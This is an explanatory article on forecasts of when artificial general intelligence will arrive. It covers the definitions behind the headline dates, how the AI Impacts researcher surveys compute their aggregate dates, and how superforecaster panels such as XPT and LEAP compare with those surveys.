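# When artificial general intelligence will arrive: expert surveys and the dispute over the burden of proof

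## What is being forecast, and what a burden of proof means for a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Published forecasts of when it will arrive range from the next few years to the next century. Some researchers survey people who work on AI. Others ask people with good records at predicting other things, or extend trends in computing power, test results or economic history. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys, polling AI researchers since 2016.

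People disagree about who bears the burden of proof when forecasting AGI. Some think that expecting AGI soon is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Others think that, after recent progress, those who expect a long wait must justify their view. It is hard to judge either side without knowing which event a forecaster has in mind and what "burden of proof" could mean for a statement about the future.

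### The milestones

Forecasters use the term AGI loosely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a standing panel of experts, gives one of the more exact definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

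Grace's surveys concern a wider milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Their other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), comes when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, with the same exclusions. The survey's median date for FAOL was about 70 years later than for HLMI, even though the two sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

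Transformative AI is defined by its consequences rather than by a list of abilities. It is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) describes AI that could bring "a new, qualitatively different future". He had in mind systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), requires that the AI could take over the world if its goals were bad and that it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

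Whether AGI has arrived can depend on the definition. Suppose that in 2030 a company sells a system that can cheaply do any job a person can do from a laptop at home, but no robot can yet fit a kitchen tap. By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI has arrived, because physical work such as plumbing doesn't count. HLMI has not, because it covers all tasks, including fitting a tap, and neither has FAOL, because it covers all occupations, including plumber. Whether the system is transformative depends on its effects. It might double the pace of science by doing the work of a million remote researchers, or its progress might be limited by how quickly people can run the experiments.

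Forecasters disagree about how long AI will take to master physical work, such as plumbing, after it masters remote work. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the gap between remote and physical work in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee could imagine an AI running a society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would narrow the gap. Two people who agree on when AI will master remote work may therefore still give dates for HLMI that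 are ten or more years apart.

Vague definitions cause a further difficulty, which grows as AGI gets nearer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from below can talk about it sensibly, but once inside the haze they can't agree on whether they have entered the cloud. He thinks we had reached the haze by early 2026, when a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

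### A timeline is a spread of probability

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the year in which a milestone arrives. Grace and colleagues estimated each respondent's timeline from three points. They asked half the respondents for the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within set numbers of years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves into a single forecast.

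The aggregate forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures are points on one rising curve, so the 50% includes the 10%, and the other 40% falls between 2027 and 2047. The year 2047 is the median, with half the probability before it and half after.

A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 fits easily with a 50% chance by 2047. If HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year after 2023, given that it has not yet arrived, that yearly chance must be about 2.8% for the total to reach 50% after 24 years. Over the first four years, the total is 1 − 0.5^(4/24), or about 11%. So anyone who puts the median at 2047 and has no particular reason to rule out the early years will put the chance by 2027 close to 10%, without needing a special theory about that year.

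The most likely single year can differ from the median. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policy maker who hears "four years" from such a forecaster will take that to mean "between three and five" and be badly misinformed. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred.

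Much apparent disagreement may come from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. "It could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are both true on Ord's distribution.

Forecasts also depend on the conditions attached to the question, which are easily lost when people repeat a headline date. Respondents in the Grace surveys gave their HLMI dates on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, to which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The result is approximate because the year and the 80% are each medians across many people.

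### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

People who argue about the burden of proof for AI forecasts may mean a low starting probability, the default position in a debate, or the evidence they would want before acting. A forecast can meet one of these demands and fail another.

Karnofsky uses two examples to explain the low starting probability. When someone declares that their startup will be the next Google, most listeners can't point to a flaw in the business plan, but they know that hardly any of the huge number of startups end up like Google. When someone says that college will be obsolete in ten years, listeners recall that it has lasted for centuries. In each case a simple comparison gives them a prior, meaning a probability held before looking at the details, and the details then have to outweigh it.

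Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

prior odds × strength of the evidence = posterior odds

The strength of the evidence is also a ratio. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

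P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H) = P(H | E) / P(not H | E)

If one startup in a million becomes a Google, and a founder has early sales figures that are a thousand times more likely in a future Google than in any other startup, the odds that this startup becomes a Google rise from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. The evidence is very strong, but the startup will still almost certainly not become a Google. Similarly, someone who starts with a 1% probability of AGI within ten years has prior odds of 1 to 99. To reach an even chance, they need evidence that is 99 times more likely if AGI arrives in that period than if it doesn't. Someone who starts at 10% needs evidence that is only 9 times more likely.

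People can therefore disagree about the prior or about the strength of the evidence. The prior depends heavily on the comparison a person starts from, and attempts to calculate one for AGI have come out far above the startup's one in a million. As an example of evidence, suppose an AI system passes a very hard programming exam. We would expect this if AGI were five years away, but also, roughly, if AI were going to master every task with a checkable answer and then stall on the rest. If the result is about equally likely in both cases, its strength is close to 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's forecast much, however impressive the exam.

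The default position in a debate is a matter of procedure. In a criminal court, the prosecution must make its case, and if it offers nothing, the accused goes free. In the debate about AI, one view likewise stands until somebody argues successfully against it, but which view that is depends largely on the audience. In 2021, Karnofsky wrote for readers likely to find the whole idea of AGI wild, and he took on the burden of persuading them. A few years later, in parts of the AI field, the people writing essays to explain themselves were those who expected to wait twenty years for AGI.

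The courtroom comparison fails in one respect: a jury can return "not guilty" without holding that the accused is innocent, whereas a forecaster has no equivalent option. Someone who doesn't believe AGI will arrive by 2036 is also making a forecast, since they put most of the probability on later years or on never. A view may remain the default if nobody argues against it, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

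The remaining sense of "burden of proof" concerns action. In a companion essay, *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky describes a sceptic who finds the arguments interesting but wants to wait until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky shares some of the sceptic's unease about how small and insular the discussion is. But he answers that if transformative AI might come within a few decades, the consensus could form too late to be useful.

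How much evidence a person needs before acting depends on what is at stake. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than C divided by L. Toby Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. The mayor should prepare even though the eruption probably won't happen. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he adds that the town needs both an evacuation plan, in case the eruption comes within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava, in case it takes ten.

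If L is large enough, this reasoning justifies almost any expense at almost any probability, so the probability still needs defending. But the reasoning does expose a common mistake, which is to argue that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and conclude that governments needn't prepare. That conclusion follows only if preparation is expensive relative to the risk.

### What "short" and "long" have come to mean

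Forecasters describe their timelines as short or long, but the meaning of those labels has changed a lot since about 2020. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described this change in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. According to Ord's summary, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and that preparation should therefore begin. People with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all. By 2025, the short camp included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an AI company, who expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Many in the long camp were now saying 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline.

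In 2021 Karnofsky felt he had to defend at length the claim that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Five years later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) used AGI in 2036 as his example of a slow outcome and remarked that even this left very little time. He said opinions within the AI industry ranged from AGI in 2028 to AGI 25 years away.

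Forecasters have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters who have published at least two dates. In 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier, during 2025 several moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The chart treats rather different milestones as equivalent, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact years.

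Not everyone has shortened their timelines. Toner's description fits people who follow AI closely and are thinking of AI that can do something like remote work. Timelines that are long in the old sense are still easy to find for more demanding milestones. Lee's median for AI that could keep itself going without any human labour is 50 years. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, while stressing that they meant something far beyond "mere" AGI. The phrase "long timelines" therefore conveys very little without a number of years and a milestone.

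The argument over these dates involves five positions. One is that practised forecasters and standing panels are a better guide than surveys of AI researchers, and another is that short timelines must overcome a strong presumption against them. Karnofsky holds that forecasts of transformative AI this century carry no extraordinary burden of proof. Cotra has directly addressed who must make the case for short timelines. Some people now hold that current trends have shifted the burden onto anyone who expects a slowdown.

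## What AI researchers have answered in surveys since 2016

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are "among the best-positioned" to make educated guesses about when AI will match human workers, because they know the technology and have watched it progress. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the answers are only part of the evidence and not a reliable guide to the truth.

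In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace also argues that guesses are worth collecting even when nobody can back them with a good quantitative model, because governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully depends on someone's view of how large its benefits and harms will be. Grace usually prefers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. But she wants readers to treat the results as rough estimates, and thinks they should often respond with more analysis rather than act on the exact numbers.

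Some questions in the 2023 survey drew on what researchers know best, their own area. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it, then extended that pace in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years obtained by asking directly about HLMI. The 19 years is probably too long for the areas concerned, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said the first half. It is unclear how well the projection applies to AI as a whole, because nobody knows what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do every task, and the median respondent had only five years in their area to extrapolate from.

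### The most recent results

The latest dates from Grace's surveys are from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote at the end of October 2025 that its results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still uses the 2023 survey for researchers' HLMI date.

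The 2047 date therefore reflects what researchers thought three years ago. The same questions would probably get different answers now, since the HLMI date came forward by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey.

Newer surveys have drawn attention for their answers to other questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to various issues. Its sample is larger than Grace's, but AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

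The closest thing to a recent timeline from people who build AI is a poll of staff at one company, Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the staff's answers with those of US adults. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Both milestones fall well short of HLMI, and people who choose to work at an AI company probably expect more from AI than researchers in general. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that the people closest to the technology expect a long wait.

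### Whom Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, and what

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of the roughly 18,500 people whose addresses worked, 15% responded.

The survey's organizers first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk.

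Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question 774. The questions differed in their definitions, and only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too.

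Half of the respondents were given set probabilities and asked for years. The other half were given set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for probabilities, which yields later dates. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50 because Grace and colleagues kept a mistake from an earlier survey so that the answers would stay comparable.

### From three answers to one date

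The year 2047 was calculated from the survey responses, and no respondent had to name it. Readers can easily misread the date if they don't know how it was calculated.

Ana and Ben are two invented respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben gives the same probabilities for periods ten times as long (30, 100 and 230 years).

The first step is to turn each person's three points into a full curve. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its density, where t is the number of years from now, is

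f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The shape k determines how the chance of arrival changes over time, and the scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If k is 1, a milestone that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving in every year. If k is greater than 1, that chance starts low and rises. Fitting means choosing the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. The fit is usually not exact, because there are only two numbers to adjust and three points to match.

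A shape of 2 suits both Ana and Ben. The probability that HLMI has arrived by year t is then

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

with θ at about 6 years for Ana and 60 for Ben.

The second step is to average the curves, year by year. The third is to find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Years from now | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | under 1% | 10% |
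| 10 | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 26 | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 180 | over 99% | 80% | 90% |

The aggregate median is 26 years, which is not close to either respondent's answer. Ana thinks HLMI will almost certainly have arrived by then, and Ben thinks it almost certainly won't have. The method averages their probabilities for each year, whereas averaging their medians would give 55 years. Averaging probabilities makes sense for someone who has no idea which of the two to trust, since that person's own probability for any year should be halfway between theirs. The result is closer to Ana's median because she puts nearly all her probability in the first few decades, while Ben spreads his over centuries.

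Ana's forecast accounts for almost all of the early part of the averaged curve. The average reaches 10% after five years, when Ben's probability is still below 1%. Similarly, the survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may come largely from a minority who thought it very close, with most of the others giving it almost no chance by then. The average therefore doesn't show that a typical researcher gave HLMI a 10% chance by that year. Showing that short timelines are a mainstream view requires looking at the individual curves as well as the average.

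When respondents wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered it as 100 million years, and found that the exact number did not affect the results. Answering "never" does affect them, however. Suppose a third respondent, Cal, answers "never" for all three probabilities. Cal's curve stays at zero, so the average of the three reaches 50% only when Ana's and Ben's probabilities add up to 150%. This moves the group's median from 26 years to 100. One person among 1,714 would not have such a large effect, but a sizeable group answering "never" would.

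The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If Ben had received the other form of the question, he would have given HLMI about a 1% chance within 10 years, 4% within 20 and 14% within 40. His median of 100 years would then have come entirely from how the gamma curve continues beyond his last point. The same applies to FAOL in the real survey. Half the respondents gave no probability for any period longer than 50 years, yet the aggregate median was 93 years away. The year 2116 depends partly on the fitted curves, which is reason enough to trust it less than 2047.

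Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. They dropped answers in which the probability that a milestone had happened fell over time, which is impossible. About 200 people had given at least one such answer. If someone typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, they changed it to 10. Adamczewski (2024) later reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and released code that lets other people run their own analyses.

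### The first survey, in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues released the results of the first survey in 2017 and published them in a journal in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of two machine-learning conferences, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS), and 352 (21%) replied.

The 2016 survey defined the two milestones as the later surveys did, and its respondents also expected machines to outperform people at all tasks well before all jobs could be automated. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), within 45 years, and of the second within about 120. It gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025.

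Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, work in retail by 2031, write a bestselling book by 2049 and perform surgery by 2053.

In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, a difference that attracted a lot of attention. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, when they grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This gap looks smaller than the one in 2016, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2016 figures compare Asia with North America alone.

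In 2023, neither respondents' years in the field nor their citation counts made a significant difference to their HLMI dates. This counts against the argument that researchers are worth asking because of what they know. If technical knowledge drove the answers, we would expect experience to matter more than where a person went to university. Respondents may all know enough that further experience adds little, or the question may be so hard that experience doesn't help.

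In late 2019, a different team surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. The team also contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. Its milestone, human-level machine intelligence, has the same initials as Grace's but a slightly lower bar, since machines need to manage only every or *almost* every task that people can currently do. The aggregate forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2060, nearly the same date as in the 2016 survey, although most of the respondents were different.

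### The thirteen-year drop

Grace and her co-authors repeated the survey between June and August 2022. They again contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, but only a random half, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted. The HLMI date had hardly changed since 2016. In the next survey, in October 2023, the HLMI date was 13 years earlier than in 2022 and the FAOL date was 48 years earlier.

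| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Two of these dates appear differently elsewhere. The 2022 HLMI date was first published as 2059, and Grace and colleagues say it changed to 2060 because of small improvements in their code and data cleaning. The October 2025 journal version of the 2023 paper gives both 2138 and 2136 as the 2016 FAOL date. The headline dates for 2023 are the same in the journal version as in the January 2024 preprint.

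ChatGPT and the much stronger GPT-4 both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and they may have changed researchers' minds. Grace and her co-authors also went from two venues to six, which could have produced earlier dates if the new respondents had shorter timelines. But in 2023, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave an HLMI date within a few months of the date the others gave, so the added venues do not explain the change.

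The shift is also unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, comparing averages that exclude the most extreme answers. The average date moved about 12 years earlier for HLMI (95% confidence interval 8 to 17) and about 38 years earlier for FAOL (13 to 62). The wide interval for FAOL makes the size of that shift much less certain, though its direction is clear.

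A change of this size in 14 months can support opposite conclusions. If researchers were responding to strong new evidence, the large revision was justified and the newer date is the better one. But AI also advanced a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and the HLMI date moved by only one year. The later jump, which followed the release of one famous product, may therefore reflect publicity as much as evidence. The surveys can't settle this, partly because they don't follow the same individuals from year to year.

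Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2027. Even so, the 10% date was nine years away in the 2016 survey and only four years away in the 2023 survey.

Respondents' forecasts differed widely in every survey. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average, but individual forecasts had not converged. Respondents seem not to have known how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

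### Particular tasks and particular jobs

The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. Each respondent estimated when four of the tasks would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

The aggregate forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. (The preprint has "all but four" in one place, but it also lists six.) Tasks with at least an even chance by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a chosen artist. The tasks expected to take longest were mostly research. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a machine-learning paper in 12 years, carry out a study and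 write a good paper of its own in 19, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27. The last figure is odd because HLMI, which could do every task better than people and so presumably mathematics too, was expected in 24 years.

The task dates moved much less than the HLMI date. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the average shift was one year earlier, with 21 tasks getting earlier dates and 11 getting later ones. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a forecast only eight years out can't move 13 years earlier, as the HLMI date did. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though HLMI had an earlier one. The form of the question may explain some of this. Respondents answer in years from the present, so a task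 that people in 2016 expected by 2020 could not get a date before 2022 in the second survey, even if AI could already do it.

Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the forecast date for automating their own occupation, AI researcher, moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This was the largest change among the four occupations. The date for surgeons moved about six years earlier and the date for retail salespeople three or four, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. AI researcher was still the last of the four in the 2023 forecast. When respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for health care.

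The date when AI can do the work of AI researchers is especially important because such AI could speed up everything that comes after it. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about a version of this argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. Yet the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would accelerate dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

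## The view that practised forecasters and standing panels are a better guide

Grace and colleagues chose their respondents for their knowledge of how AI systems work, which is a different skill from putting good probabilities on the future. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent two decades scoring the predictions of political experts and found that many did little better than simple rules of thumb. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, where the economist Ezra Karger directs research. The Institute surveys experts alongside people whose past predictions have been scored. It gives both groups precise questions, asks for written reasons, and surveys the same people repeatedly.

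The heads of AI companies also know the technology, but they have something to sell. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), remarked that some of the grandest claims about AI may come "with at least one eye on marketing".

### What a record of accuracy adds

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock and Karger, list what they think goes wrong in surveys of AI experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Most surveys draw on authors at a few big conferences, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. A single survey can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. If a question is vague, two people with opposite views can both claim to have been right, so nobody learns whom to trust. Respondents are short of time, and they lose nothing by answering carelessly or by stating what they hope for instead of what they expect.

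Most people with the title "superforecaster" finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Forecasters who finish near the top by luck should fall back towards the average the following year, but the superforecasters as a group stayed accurate for several years. This is good evidence of skill on the kind of question they were answering.

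Scoring is meant to make honesty pay. A common rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is q but states p, the expected penalty is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the person states, and it is smallest when p equals q. If a forecaster privately believes there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date but says 5% to sound sober, the expected penalty rises from 0.16 to about 0.18. An ordinary survey has no such penalty, so respondents can sound as sober or as bold as they like.

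Paying forecasters for accuracy works only if the event is close enough to score, so nobody can pay a forecaster in 2026 for being right about 2100. Murphy and colleagues therefore mix questions that resolve within months with questions about 2040 and beyond, and plan to check whether people who do well on the near questions answer the distant ones differently from everyone else. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades, and there is little evidence either way.

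### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's first large attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran for four months in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post co-written with the Institute, describes the design and collects the results on AI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI and others in nuclear weapons, biological risks or catastrophic risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasons as well as for good forecasts.

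For distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so nobody has to wait for the event. The method's weakness is that it rewards knowing what the group thinks, and the group may be wrong.

The AGI question asked by when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The median answers were:

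| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Fewer than half of the superforecasters answered, and only five AI experts did, so the experts' median is just one person's answer. The superforecasters' figures come from a larger sample, but about 30 people is still small compared with the 1,714 who answered Grace's HLMI question.

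The resolution rule is also odd because it leaves the decision to Bostrom, who might set a high bar or a low one. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the forecasts for that year can hardly depend on his judgment. Participants presumably forecast whether AGI would exist by then, each with their own idea of what Bostrom would count.

Another question in the tournament avoided this by listing the tests a single "advanced AI" system would have to meet: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview standard, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. These tests are much less demanding than most definitions of AGI, and the superforecasters seem to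 have seen them that way, since a straight line between their 2050 and 2100 figures on the Bostrom question puts an even chance of AGI at about 2077.

Discussion brought the superforecasters' answers on the Bostrom question closer together. Their standard deviation fell by 42% over the tournament, while that of the AI experts roughly tripled, though with only five experts, one change of mind could have caused that. Teams that favoured earlier dates pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power and data. Those who favoured later dates replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years, and that the scaling laws might fail, so that further progress would depend on new breakthroughs.

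A follow-up survey makes the forecasts harder to rely on. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organizers asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%, while a straight line through their answers to the Bostrom question gives about 42% for the same year. The demanding definition must explain some of the gap, but the follow-up answers were also inconsistent with each other. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed with the nearly identical claim that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years".

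Participants in the follow-up weren't paid for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers, so Hadshar treats it as a cross-check rather than a correction. Even so, the results suggest that these forecasters had no settled estimate, and that people with a good record of forecasting elections and wars can still be swayed by the wording of a question about AGI.

Hadshar acknowledges a larger doubt about superforecasters, who earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions. There is limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects, forecasts decades ahead, or unprecedented events, and forecasting AGI involves all three. The tournament has since provided a partial test. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that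 had resolved by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, so training or knowledge of some kind helps. But their similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% by 2030 to the AI experts' 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a survey meant to run for at least three years. When Murphy and colleagues reported on the first three rounds in November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organizers looked for people a government would probably consult. They drew up lists of highly cited authors, writers of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology and research staff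 at policy institutes. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Each round has five or six questions and should take an expert 30 to 40 minutes. The questions cover what goes into AI (money, electricity), what it can do, how widely people use it and what effects it has. One question was how many US working hours would involve generative AI by 2030, and another was whether AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Forecasters see past figures before they answer. For quantities, they usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile to show how unsure they are, and they write out their reasons for all their answers. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy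 and for the best explanations.

The median expert on the panel spent 44 minutes on a round and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 Grace survey. The extra time doesn't guarantee that every forecast was carefully considered. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his early forecasts for it "rushed" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

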